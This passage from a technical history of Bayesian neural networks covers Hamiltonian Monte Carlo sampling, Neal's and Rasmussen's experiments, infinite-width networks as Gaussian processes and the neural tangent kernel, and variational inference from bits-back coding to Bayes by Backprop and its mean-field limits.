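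$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(\theta).$$
3. Compute the change in total energy, $\Delta H$, between the start and the end of the trajectory. Accept the new $\theta$ with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta H})$, and otherwise keep the old one.

For a single weight with $M(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, the gradient is $\theta$. The sampler starts from $\theta=1$ and $r=0$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$. The first half-step changes the momentum to −0.25, the full step moves the weight to 0.875, and the last half-step changes the momentum to −0.469. The total energy falls from 0.5 to 0.383 + 0.110 = 0.493, so the sampler accepts the move.

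Exact motion would conserve the total energy, and the sampler would accept every trajectory. The leapfrog method makes small errors, which the acceptance test corrects for. The correction is exact because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume, so they don't concentrate probability in some regions. In the example, a step from $\theta=0.875$ with the momentum flipped to +0.469 leads back to $\theta=1$ and $r=0$. The step size still has to be small enough. With $\varepsilon=2.5$, the same start leads to $\theta=-2.125$ and an energy of 3.25, which the sampler would accept only 6% of the time, and further steps would make the energy grow without limit.

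With a suitable step size, the error tends to oscillate instead of building up. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) shows a 100-step trajectory for an image classifier with 239,370 weights, along which the total energy stayed within roughly 0.3 of its starting value. The puck can therefore travel far and still end at a point the sampler is likely to accept. In the 1,000-weight Gaussian, six leapfrog steps of size 0.25 reach a setting almost unrelated to the starting one, and the sampler accepts about 80% of such trajectories. The random walk needed nearly 900 proposals to get comparably far.

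The advantage is greater still in a long, narrow valley, a common shape for a network's posterior. Suppose the valley is 1 unit long and 0.01 wide, so that steps can't be much larger than 0.01. The puck moves steadily and covers the valley's length in about 100 steps. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 10,000.

Leapfrog steps closely resemble ordinary training by gradient descent with momentum. Ordinary training has something like friction, which brings the weights to rest at a local minimum of the energy. HMC has no friction, and the fresh momentum at each update moves the weights to higher or lower energies.

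### Sampling the prior's scale

The update above holds the prior variance fixed. MacKay chose its inverse, $\alpha$, by maximising the evidence, while Neal sampled it along with the other unknowns. In 1992 Neal updated the weights and their scales in the same HMC trajectories. He later alternated between HMC for the weights and Gibbs sampling for $\alpha$, which draws one unknown from its exact distribution given the current values of all the others.

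That distribution is simple if $\alpha$ has a Gamma prior, $p(\alpha)\propto\alpha^{a/2-1}e^{-a\alpha/2\mu}$, which has mean $\mu$ and is vague when $a$ is small. Given $k$ weights that share this $\alpha$, the new distribution is again a Gamma, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and mean

$$\frac{a+k}{a/\mu+\sum_i\theta_i^2}.$$

Suppose ten weights have squares that sum to 2.5, with $a=0.5$ and $\mu=400$. The Gamma distribution for $\alpha$ then has a mean of 4.2, which corresponds to a typical weight of about 0.49. The sampler draws a new $\alpha$ from this distribution and then updates the weights again. For ARD, it draws a separate $\alpha$ for each input in the same way.

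When the prior is vague, the mean of $\alpha$ is close to $k/\sum_i\theta_i^2$. MacKay objected to this formula for weights at a peak, where the undetermined ones are close to zero and make the estimate of $\alpha$ too large. When the weights are sampled, the undetermined ones have their full random size, so it is correct to count them. Sampling therefore does the averaging that MacKay and Wolpert both regarded as ideal, without the Gaussian approximation they disagreed about.

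Keeping the two updates apart also has a practical benefit, because it lets Neal choose a different step size for each weight. A weight on an input with large values, for example, needs smaller steps. Neal sets the step sizes from the current values of $\alpha$, which is valid only if $\alpha$ stays fixed during the trajectory.

### The robot arm again

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal tested HMC on MacKay's robot arm, again with 200 training examples. He used a network with 16 hidden units and 82 weights, whereas MacKay had compared networks of different sizes. Each run had 500 trajectories of 1,000 leapfrog steps, and he discarded the first 250 trajectories. A run computed the gradient over the full training set 500,000 times, which took about four hours on a computer rated at 25 million instructions per second.

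In the run Neal shows, averaging the outputs of the last 250 networks gave a squared error of 0.00559 on 200 test cases. Noise alone contributes 0.005 on average, so there was little left to gain. The result was slightly better than any Neal obtained with ordinary training. Without weight decay, ordinary training began to overfit, and knowing when to stop would have required a validation set. With good decay constants it did not overfit, but Neal had taken those constants from his Bayesian runs. The sampled networks' predictions also spread out, as they should, for joint angles outside the training range.

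In that paper, Neal compared HMC only with ordinary training and did not report an error figure for MacKay's Gaussian method. The experiment shows that sampling was feasible and needed no search over network sizes, but it does not show that the Gaussian approximation made MacKay's results less accurate.

Neal also tried leaving out the acceptance test. He used the same step size, for which HMC rejected about 10% of trajectories, and got comparable errors. At two and a half times that step size, the simulation became unstable twice. He concluded that the uncorrected version could give good results and was simpler, though HMC might be more robust.

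### Rasmussen's comparison

In 1995 Carl Rasmussen, also at Toronto, compared the two Bayesian approaches directly in *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning*. He used five regression tasks, including predicting car prices, house prices and fuel consumption. The full training sets had 80 to 256 examples, and he also trained on halves, quarters and eighths of them. He chose networks with at least as many weights as examples, and kept the sampler's settings the same throughout. His trajectories were shorter than Neal's, at 200 steps, but he carried over most of the momentum from each to the next. This kept the weights moving in a consistent direction while letting him update $\alpha$ more often.

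The other methods were MacKay's evidence framework, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks tuned by cross-validation, Gaussian process regression (which puts a prior directly on functions), and MARS (which builds a curve out of simple splines). The errors below are fractions of the variance of the test targets, averaged over all tasks and training-set sizes with a geometric mean.

| Method | Squared error | Computing time per training set |
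|---|---|---|
| HMC networks | 0.283 | 1 to 8 hours |
| Gaussian process | 0.304 | – |
| Ordinary network ensemble | 0.339 | several hours for the largest sets |
| Evidence framework | 0.364 | up to 1 hour |
| MARS | 0.371 | under 1 minute |

HMC's error was 22% below that of the evidence framework. Computing time may explain part of the gap, since HMC ran for up to eight hours and the evidence framework stopped after an hour or 1,000 networks. But more time would not have removed the framework's Gaussian approximation, which Rasmussen considered doubtful when a model is large relative to its data. The evidence framework also did worse than the ensemble of non-Bayesian networks.

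No method in the ranking did well on every task, and Rasmussen cautioned that some of the differences were probably not statistically significant. HMC's main strength was consistency, because no other method ever beat it by much. It generally did well on the smallest training sets, of 10 to 32 examples, which supports Neal's claim that one need not shrink the network to suit the data. However, its lead over Gaussian processes, which needed no network, was only 7%.

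### The 2003 feature-selection challenge

A larger test came from a competition at the 2003 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, describe five two-class classification problems, with data that included mass spectrometry, drug discovery, text and handwritten digits. The cases had between 500 and 100,000 features, some of which were decoys that carried no information about the class. One problem had 10,000 features and only 100 training examples. The organisers concealed what the data were, so that specialists would have no advantage. Seventy-eight research groups took part, of which 20 qualified for the first ranking.

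Neal won with his colleague Jianguo Zhang. They first reduced each data set to at most a few hundred features, either by testing each feature separately for a link to the class or by principal component analysis, which combines many features into a few new ones. They then used Bayesian classifiers with ARD priors to determine which of these features mattered. For some of the data sets they used Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian clustering method Neal had invented, and classified each case by its nearest neighbours in the tree.

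The winning entry had a balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for the two classes) of 6.84% over the five problems. Neal's best entry with Bayesian networks but no trees had 8.20%, and the highest-scoring entry from another team had 9.07%. In a second round a week later, entrants could also train on the validation labels, and the rates were 6.48% for the winning entry, 7.13% for Neal's best without trees, and 7.78% for the best from another team.

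Bayesian neural networks alone therefore beat the other teams, but by a much smaller margin than the winning entry did. The trees had an extra advantage because Neal and Zhang built them from the unlabelled test cases as well as the training data. The rules allowed this, but only one other group in the organisers' survey of leading entrants did it. The simple filtering at the start also removed some of the irrelevant features that ARD was meant to suppress. Still, Guyon and colleagues concluded that flexible classifiers need not overfit, even when features outnumber examples by orders of magnitude, as long as something restrains them. Most of the leading teams used kernel methods such as support vector machines, then the dominant approach.

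### Why the method stayed small

Neal later judged that HMC works very well on problems of moderate scale. The main obstacle to larger problems is that every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the full data set. Neal's 500,000 gradients on the robot arm were feasible with 200 examples, but with 50,000 examples each would take 250 times as much computation, even without a larger network. Ordinary training avoids this by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. In HMC, the noise in such estimates would disturb the total energy, and the acceptance test requires the probability of all the data anyway. As a partial remedy, Neal describes splitting each leapfrog step into several smaller ones that use different portions of the data. On large, repetitive data sets this allows the full step to be larger, but the sampler still goes through every example.

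It is also hard to know when the chain has reached the posterior. On the robot arm problem, the training and test errors soon levelled off, but the scales of the weights took a hundred or more trajectories to settle, so judging by the errors alone would have meant collecting samples too early. Rasmussen found that a run could get stuck for a long time with both the weights and their prior variances very small, so he held the variances at 1 for the first 1,000 leapfrog steps. Running chains from different starting points can reveal a problem if their predictions differ, but even chains that agree may all have missed the same region.

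Finally, the user has to store the sampled networks and run all of them for every prediction. Rasmussen's averages used 4,000 hidden units in total, or 1,000 networks when each had four units. That was easy with networks this small, but storing 250 copies of a network with a billion weights would mean storing 250 billion numbers.

Faster computers have eased these limits but not removed them. In 2022 Neal reported a run on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the classifier with 239,370 weights. Each iteration required 200 passes through the training images, and 500 iterations took 11 days on a graphics card that could perform 19 trillion operations per second. He left out the acceptance test for the first 300 iterations to save time. The year before, a team had used 512 of Google's specialised processors to sample a larger image classifier.

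## Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes, 1994 onward

With the priors from Neal's thesis, a network with infinitely many hidden units becomes a Gaussian process. Its posterior predictive has a closed form for regression, so there is no need to sample the weights. But the infinite network no longer learns features, and much of the later research concerns how serious that loss is.

### A prior placed directly on functions

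Predictions depend on the weights only through the function the network computes, so one can skip the weights and put a prior on functions. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is fully specified by a mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function, or kernel, $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. When that covariance is high, learning one value greatly reduces uncertainty about the other.

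Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the $N$ training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x^*$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the observed targets $y$ gives

$$\text{mean}=k_*^T(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^T(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_* .$$

This variance is the epistemic part, and adding $\sigma^2$ gives the total variance. For a given kernel, the error bars depend only on where the training inputs lie, not on the targets.

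### Widening the hidden layer

Take the earlier network $f(x)=b+\sum_j v_jh_j(x)$, now with $H$ hidden units and independent priors on all its weights. The bias $b$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_b^2$, each output weight $v_j$ has mean 0 and variance $\omega^2/H$, and the weights into every hidden unit have the same distribution. Grosse (2021), in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, derives the limit in a few lines. The output has mean zero, and its covariance at two inputs is

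$$\sigma_b^2+\sum_{j,l}\mathbb{E}[v_jv_l]\,\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)h_l(x')]=\sigma_b^2+\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')].$$

The terms with $j\neq l$ vanish because the output weights are independent with mean zero. The remaining $H$ terms are equal, and their number cancels the $1/H$ in the variance. Without that scaling, the output's variance would grow in proportion to the width. Since the output is a sum of independent, identically distributed terms with finite variance, the central limit theorem implies that its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a Gaussian process.

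Rectified linear units make a good worked case. Suppose they have no biases, the inputs have length 1, the input weights are standard Gaussians, $\omega=1$ and $\sigma_b=0$. The sum $z$ entering a unit is then a standard Gaussian. The unit passes it on only when it is positive, so $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is half of $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, and the output's variance is 0.5. For two inputs at right angles, the sums are independent, and the expected product is the square of $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)]=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The covariance is therefore $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$ and the correlation is about 0.32. The outputs are correlated even though each unit responds independently to the two inputs, because the responses are never negative and the same output weight multiplies both. For an angle $\phi$ between the inputs, the kernel is

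$$k=\frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\phi+(\pi-\phi)\cos\phi\big).$$

Suppose a noise-free observation gives an output of 1 at one input. For an input 45 degrees away, the predicted mean is 0.76 and the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.21. At right angles, the mean is 0.32 and the variance is 0.45. At the opposite input, the observation doesn't change the mean or the variance.

The same kernel shows how averaging over networks can help with a problem of single networks built from these units, whose confidence keeps growing as the input is scaled up. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies both the predicted mean and its standard deviation by ten, so a classifier that uses both becomes no more confident. A single network produces the larger output without a standard deviation to offset it.

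A finite network matches the limit only roughly. In the example, one random draw of the hidden units gives an output variance that typically differs from 0.5 by a fraction $2.2/\sqrt H$, or 22% with 100 units and 2% with 10,000. In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams (1996) compared finite networks with the Gaussian process on data drawn from that process, using one input. The networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, though ten were enough for some data sets.

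If the prior on the output weights narrows as the network gets wider, adding units doesn't make the functions drawn from the prior any more complicated. Their shape depends on other choices, such as the prior on the input weights and the activation function. In Neal's plots of networks with 1,000 tanh units, raising the standard deviation of the input weights from 1 to 5 made the functions much wigglier. Replacing tanh with step functions made them jagged, like the path of a diffusing particle. Fitting a huge network to a few points by maximising the likelihood still risks overfitting, but a Bayesian who averages over the posterior doesn't have that reason to match the network's size to the amount of data.

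### Closed-form kernels and the turn away from networks

To use the limit, one needs a formula for $\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')]$. Williams derived it for two kinds of hidden unit. One is the error function, an S-shaped curve very similar to tanh. If $\tilde x$ is the input with a 1 added in front for the bias, and the input weights have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2\tilde x^T\Sigma\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\tilde x^T\Sigma\tilde x)(1+2\tilde x'^T\Sigma\tilde x')}} .$$

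Far from the origin this approaches $1-2\phi/\pi$, which is 0 for inputs at right angles and −1 for opposite inputs. The rectified units gave correlations of 0.32 and 0 in the same two cases, so choosing a different unit means making a different assumption about the function. Williams also considered a unit whose response is a Gaussian centred at a random point. As the centres spread over the whole space, the kernel becomes proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/4\sigma_g^2)$, where $\sigma_g$ is the Gaussian's width. This is the squared-exponential kernel, one of the most popular in the field.

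Williams noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. The computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples and does not depend on the number of hidden units. Constants such as $\omega$ must be held fixed during the calculation, because weights that share an unknown variance are not independent and the central limit theorem no longer applies. HMC can then sample those few constants, which is far easier than sampling every weight.

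The cubic growth in computing time is an obstacle on large data sets. With 50,000 examples, the matrix $K$ has 2.5 billion entries. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, wrote that common exact methods could handle a few thousand examples, although one team had used parallel graphics cards to handle a million.

This trade-off was worthwhile for the data sets of the 1990s, since Gaussian processes had nearly matched HMC networks in Rasmussen's comparison. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits Neal's discovery with triggering a move from neural networks towards Gaussian processes. *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) recounts that researchers had grown frustrated with the many design choices that networks required and the lack of a principled way to make them.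 It quotes MacKay's question from 1998, "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?"

### Hidden units that no longer matter

MacKay feared that hidden units in infinitely wide networks would lose their ability to discover useful features of the data. Neal points out that no individual hidden unit has any importance in the Gaussian limit, because every output weight shrinks towards zero. The hidden layer then affects predictions only through the kernel, which is fixed before any targets are observed. If a network has two outputs, the two functions are independent in the limit, so data on one task cannot improve predictions on the other, even though both outputs use the same hidden units.

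The loss can greatly increase the amount of data needed. If a small network generated the data, a Gaussian process generally needs on the order of $d^s$ examples to learn features of order $s$ in $d$ inputs, while a network of the right size needs roughly as many examples as it has weights. With 100 inputs and third-order features, the Gaussian process needs on the order of a million examples, and a network with ten hidden units needs about a thousand.

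Neal's remedy was to change the prior on the output weights. The central limit theorem requires finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. If a distribution is stable with index $\alpha$, the sum of $H$ independent draws, divided by $H^{1/\alpha}$, has the same distribution as a single draw. The Gaussian has $\alpha=2$, and the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier, has $\alpha=1$. With tanh units and a Cauchy prior whose width shrinks as $1/H$, the network again has a sensible limit, but a few weights stay large. If the width is exactly $1/H$, the expected number of weights above 0.1 in size is about six, whether the network has a thousand units or a million. Under a Gaussian prior with variance $1/H$, a network with 10,000 units would almost never have one that large.

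Those few hidden units can represent features found in the data. Outputs can also share these features if the prior makes the weights leaving the same unit depend on one another. However, the limit no longer has simple formulas. In 2022 Neal saw no feasible way to do inference with the limiting process directly, and concluded that "actual networks might be useful after all". *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) supplied a workable method for networks with one hidden layer. It represents the heavy-tailed process as a Gaussian process with additional random quantities, so the usual formulas apply once those quantities are known.

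Wilson and colleagues put a network inside the kernel. The network transforms the inputs, a standard kernel compares the transformed inputs, and gradient ascent on the evidence tunes the weights and the kernel's constants together. On a regression task with 53,500 examples and 385 inputs taken from CT scans, the root-mean-square error was 7.13 for a squared-exponential kernel, 0.59 for the best kernel without a network, 0.41 for an ordinary deep network, and 0.34 for the combination of network and kernel. Learned features clearly helped on that task, but on another with 8,192 examples, the combination had an error of 0.23, against 0.20 for the best kernel without a network. Tuning so many weights by maximising the evidence also risks the overfitting that Lotfi and colleagues later demonstrated.

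### Deep networks

Neal's argument covers one hidden layer. Two decades later, with deep networks in wide use, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to many. The central limit theorem applies to each layer in turn. If the sums entering one layer are Gaussian with kernel $k_\ell$, the sums entering the next are Gaussian with kernel

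$$k_{\ell+1}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[g(z)g(z')],$$

where $g$ is the activation function and $z,z'$ are Gaussian with the covariances that $k_\ell$ assigns to the two inputs. For rectified units without biases, the correlation between inputs at right angles is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Depth therefore makes unrelated inputs look more and more alike. For tanh networks with large weights the drift goes the other way, until almost identical inputs give unrelated outputs. Grosse recommends choosing the weight variances at the boundary between these regimes.

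These results are about the prior, but for a fixed training set they carry over to the posterior. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, so if the prior over those outputs converges to a Gaussian process, the posterior converges too. For regression, the Gaussian process formulas then give the exact predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which makes them useful for checking approximations. Mean-field inference fails this check because its average prediction goes to zero in wide networks, whatever the data.

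Matthews and colleagues recommended that experiments on Bayesian networks routinely include the corresponding Gaussian process. If the network performs no better than the Gaussian process, one may as well use the exact formulas. They also warned that Gaussian process behaviour may be unwelcome in deep learning, since a deep network in the infinite-width limit is equivalent to a flat model with fixed features.

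### Gradient descent leads to a different kernel

Most people train networks by gradient descent, and very wide networks trained this way have a limit of their own. For squared error $\frac12\sum_n(f(x_n)-y_n)^2$, a small gradient step changes the output at $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_n\Theta(x,x_n)\big(f(x_n)-y_n\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^T\,\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

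The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how far a step that corrects the output at one input also moves the output at another. In an ordinary network it changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that in a suitably scaled infinite network it stays fixed, because the weights barely have to move to fit the data. Training then follows a linear equation, which ends at

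$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta_*^T\Theta^{-1}(y-f_0),$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the random starting function, $\Theta_*$ and $\Theta$ hold the tangent kernel's values as $k_*$ and $K$ did before, and the last $f_0$ is the vector of starting outputs at the training inputs.

The formula resembles the Gaussian process mean but uses a different kernel. The Bayesian kernel depends only on the final hidden layer's outputs, while the tangent kernel also includes the effect of adjusting the earlier weights. In the rectified-unit example, this raises the kernel's value at a single input from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the value for inputs at right angles at 0.159. After an observation of 1, networks trained from many random starts predict 0.16 on average at an input at right angles to the observed one, whereas the Bayesian posterior predicts 0.32. The difference is mainly in the mean, as the variance of the networks'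 predictions is 0.46 and the posterior's is 0.45.

Juengermann and colleagues conclude that fully training an ensemble of wide networks does not sample from any proper Bayesian posterior. Training only the output layer, with the random hidden layers fixed, does sample from one. In 2020 Bobby He and colleagues modified the training of the full network so that the ensemble samples from a true posterior, with the tangent kernel as the prior covariance.

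It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary networks. According to Grosse, finite networks follow the linear equation closely if they are wider than usual and train on the full data set with a small learning rate. But networks restricted to linear behaviour still performed worse than the best ordinary ones, so he thought real networks probably do more than combine random features.

### Letting the data grow with the width

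The limits above keep the training set fixed as the width grows, but networks used in practice often have far more training examples than hidden units. For example, the classifier that Neal trained on 45,000 images had at most 128 units in any fully connected layer. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, study a limit in which the number of examples $N$ and the width $H$ grow in proportion, and the network still learns features.

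Each setting of the hidden weights gives a slightly different kernel. The prior penalises departures from the average kernel with a strength proportional to $H$, while the data favour departures that fit the targets better, with a strength proportional to $N$. If $N$ is fixed as $H$ grows, the penalty dominates and the kernel cannot adapt, but if $N/H$ is fixed, the two effects remain in balance and the kernel can still adapt.

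A network with one hidden layer, one output and no activation function is simple enough to solve. For given output weights, its function is a Gaussian process with kernel $Qk$, where $Q=\sum_jv_j^2$ averages 1 under the prior. Assume noise-free targets and few enough examples for a linear function to fit them, and let $s=y^TK^{-1}y/N$ be the targets' squared size relative to what $k$ predicts. In a large network, the most probable $Q$ satisfies

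$$Q^2-(1-a)\,Q-a\,s=0,\qquad a=N/H .$$

If the targets are twice as large as expected, $s$ is 4. $Q$ is then 1.03 with 100 hidden units per example, close to the Gaussian process value of 1. It rises to 2 with one unit per example and to 3.9 with 100 examples per unit. The rescaling leaves the mean prediction unchanged but multiplies its variance by $Q$. A finite network can therefore adjust the width of its error bars to fit the targets, which the infinite network with a fixed prior cannot do.

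MacKay did something similar when he re-estimated $\alpha$ from the data. Helias and colleagues cite a theorem that makes the connection exact for linear networks, where an infinitely deep network with a fixed prior has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior maximises the evidence.

Rescaling alone is a weak kind of feature learning, because it doesn't change which inputs the network treats as similar. In one current theory, much the same rescaling describes nonlinear networks, while in another the kernel can change shape in response to the targets. Helias and colleagues derive both theories and explain how they relate. They consider feature learning central to why networks need fewer examples than the corresponding Gaussian processes. They assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so their analysis doesn't establish whether the learned error bars remain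 reliable under distribution shift.

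## Variational inference and minibatch sampling, 1993 to 2015 and after

Deep networks learn from small random batches of data, but MacKay's and Neal's methods needed the whole training set at once. Two approaches remove this requirement. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation, which works with noisy gradients. Stochastic gradient samplers keep the Markov chain but leave out the acceptance test.

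### The cost of describing a network

Variational inference for neural networks began as an argument about compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who must transmit the training targets to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights and its errors, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct the targets. The best network makes the whole message shortest. If the sender transmits every weight to the same fine precision, the message length is squared error plus weight decay, up to a constant. But this wastes bits, because many weights can change a little without much effect on the outputs.

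Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution, independent of the others. The sender draws a precise value from it and transmits that. Once the receiver has the targets, they can rerun the training, recover the distribution and work out which random bits the sender used for the draw. Those bits count as a refund. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" idea to Wallace in 1990. For a weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the net cost in nats is

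$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{s}{\tau}+\frac{\mu^2+\tau^2-s^2}{2s^2}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $s=1$ and $\mu=1$, the divergence is 2.3 nats for a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.8 nats for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training therefore makes a weight more precise only if this improves the fit by more than it increases the divergence.

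They tested the method on peptide molecules, with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Its squared error on test data was 29% of the error from always predicting the mean, compared with 32% for carefully tuned weight decay and 97% for no penalty. But the solution that minimized the full objective ignored the inputs and always predicted the mean, which they called "a serious embarrassment". They avoided it by multiplying the objective's term for the weights by 0.05 at first and raising that factor in stages.

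### The evidence lower bound

The same objective follows from Bayes' rule. Let $q(\theta)$ be any distribution over the weights. Writing out the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid D)\big).$$

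A KL divergence is never negative, so the sum of the first two terms is a lower bound on the log evidence. The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior, without requiring knowledge of $p(D)$. The negative of the bound is Hinton and van Camp's message length. The bound suits minibatches because the log-likelihood is a sum over examples. With $N$ examples and batches of $n$, multiplying a batch's sum by $N/n$ gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum.

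Restricting $q$ to a simple family makes the problem manageable. The mean-field approximation treats all weights as independent and usually gives each a Gaussian distribution, which requires only a mean and a variance per weight.

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), estimated it by drawing weights from $q$, which works for almost any network. He trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights to transcribe phonemes. The error rate was 23.8% with a learned variance for each weight, 25.4% with fixed noise on the weights, and 27.1% with ordinary maximum likelihood. Learning the variances took 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for maximum likelihood. Graves reported that the mean weights alone predicted well, so the experiment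 mainly tested whether the method limits overfitting.

### Gradients from random draws

Graves approximated the gradient for the variances with squared gradients, which introduced a bias. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed it with the reparameterisation trick. They wrote each weight as $\theta_i=\mu_i+\tau_iz_i$, where $z_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. The distribution of $z_i$ doesn't depend on $\mu_i$ or $\tau_i$, so one can differentiate inside the expectation using the chain rule. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $\theta_i$. With a Gaussian prior, the gradients of the negative bound are

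$$\nabla_{\mu_i}=\mathbb{E}[g_i]+\frac{\mu_i}{s^2},\qquad \nabla_{\tau_i}=\mathbb{E}[g_iz_i]+\frac{\tau_i}{s^2}-\frac1{\tau_i}.$$

Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw $z$ and compute the weights $\theta=\mu+\tau z$.
2. Compute $g$ at those weights by ordinary backpropagation on a batch, scaled by $N/n$.
3. Put this single draw in place of the expectations.
4. Take a gradient step in $\mu$ and $\tau$. (Blundell and colleagues set $\tau=\log(1+e^\rho)$ and adjust $\rho$, so that $\tau$ stays positive.)

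At the optimum the gradient for $\tau_i$ is zero. Integration by parts turns $\mathbb{E}[g_iz_i]$ into $\tau_i$ times the average second derivative of the negative log-likelihood, so

$$\frac1{\tau_i^2}=\frac1{s^2}+\mathbb{E}_q\Big[-\frac{\partial^2\log p(D\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_i^2}\Big].$$

The right-hand side resembles a diagonal entry of MacKay's matrix $A$, with the curvature averaged over $q$ instead of measured at the peak.

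A gradient estimated from a single draw is noisy. Suppose $s=1$ and the negative log-likelihood is a parabola with curvature 99 and its minimum at 1, so the best $\tau$ is 0.1. At $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.2$, the true gradient for $\tau$ is 15, so a gradient descent step correctly narrows the distribution. The draw $z=-1$ gives an estimate of 64.5, but $z=1$ gives −34.5, which would widen the distribution.

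Blundell and colleagues tested their method, Bayes by Backprop, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using networks with two layers of 1,200 units. The test error was 1.32%, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training and 1.36% for dropout, which deletes units at random during training. The prior was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and with a single Gaussian instead, the error was 2.04%, worse than ordinary training. Adjusting the prior during training, as MacKay had done with $\alpha$, also gave worse results, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights.

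They used the uncertainty in a simulated task where an agent decides which mushrooms to eat. Eating a poisonous mushroom loses the agent 35 points half the time, and the agent learns the outcome only if it eats. An agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about 1,000 steps. An agent that drew fresh weights from $q$ for each decision tried both eating and not eating from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

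### Where independent weights fail

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that a Bayesian network with a mean-field Gaussian posterior often can't be uncertain in a gap between two clusters of data, where people commonly hope it will be. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. If two points lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then the output variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of the two points, it can't exceed about 0.14 at those closer points, however wide the gap.

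The reason lies in the independence of the output weights. For fixed input weights, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[b]+\sum_j\mathrm{Var}[v_j]\,h_j(x)^2 .$$

Each $h_j(x)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum. Between any two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Random input weights add a term that is not convex but has a similar bound. In the exact posterior the weights are correlated, so their effects can cancel near the data without cancelling in the gap.

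No choice of prior or optimiser can remove this limit. Foong and colleagues compared the approximation with HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process on two clusters of points. Both references gave much higher uncertainty in the gap than near the data, while the mean-field network gave the same uncertainty in both places. Foong and colleagues also proved a similar limit for dropout interpreted as variational inference. With two hidden layers, mean-field distributions can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but in experiments, maximising the bound still tended to produce overconfident distributions. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linearised Laplace approximation, essentially MacKay's error bars, did far better, though it scales less well.

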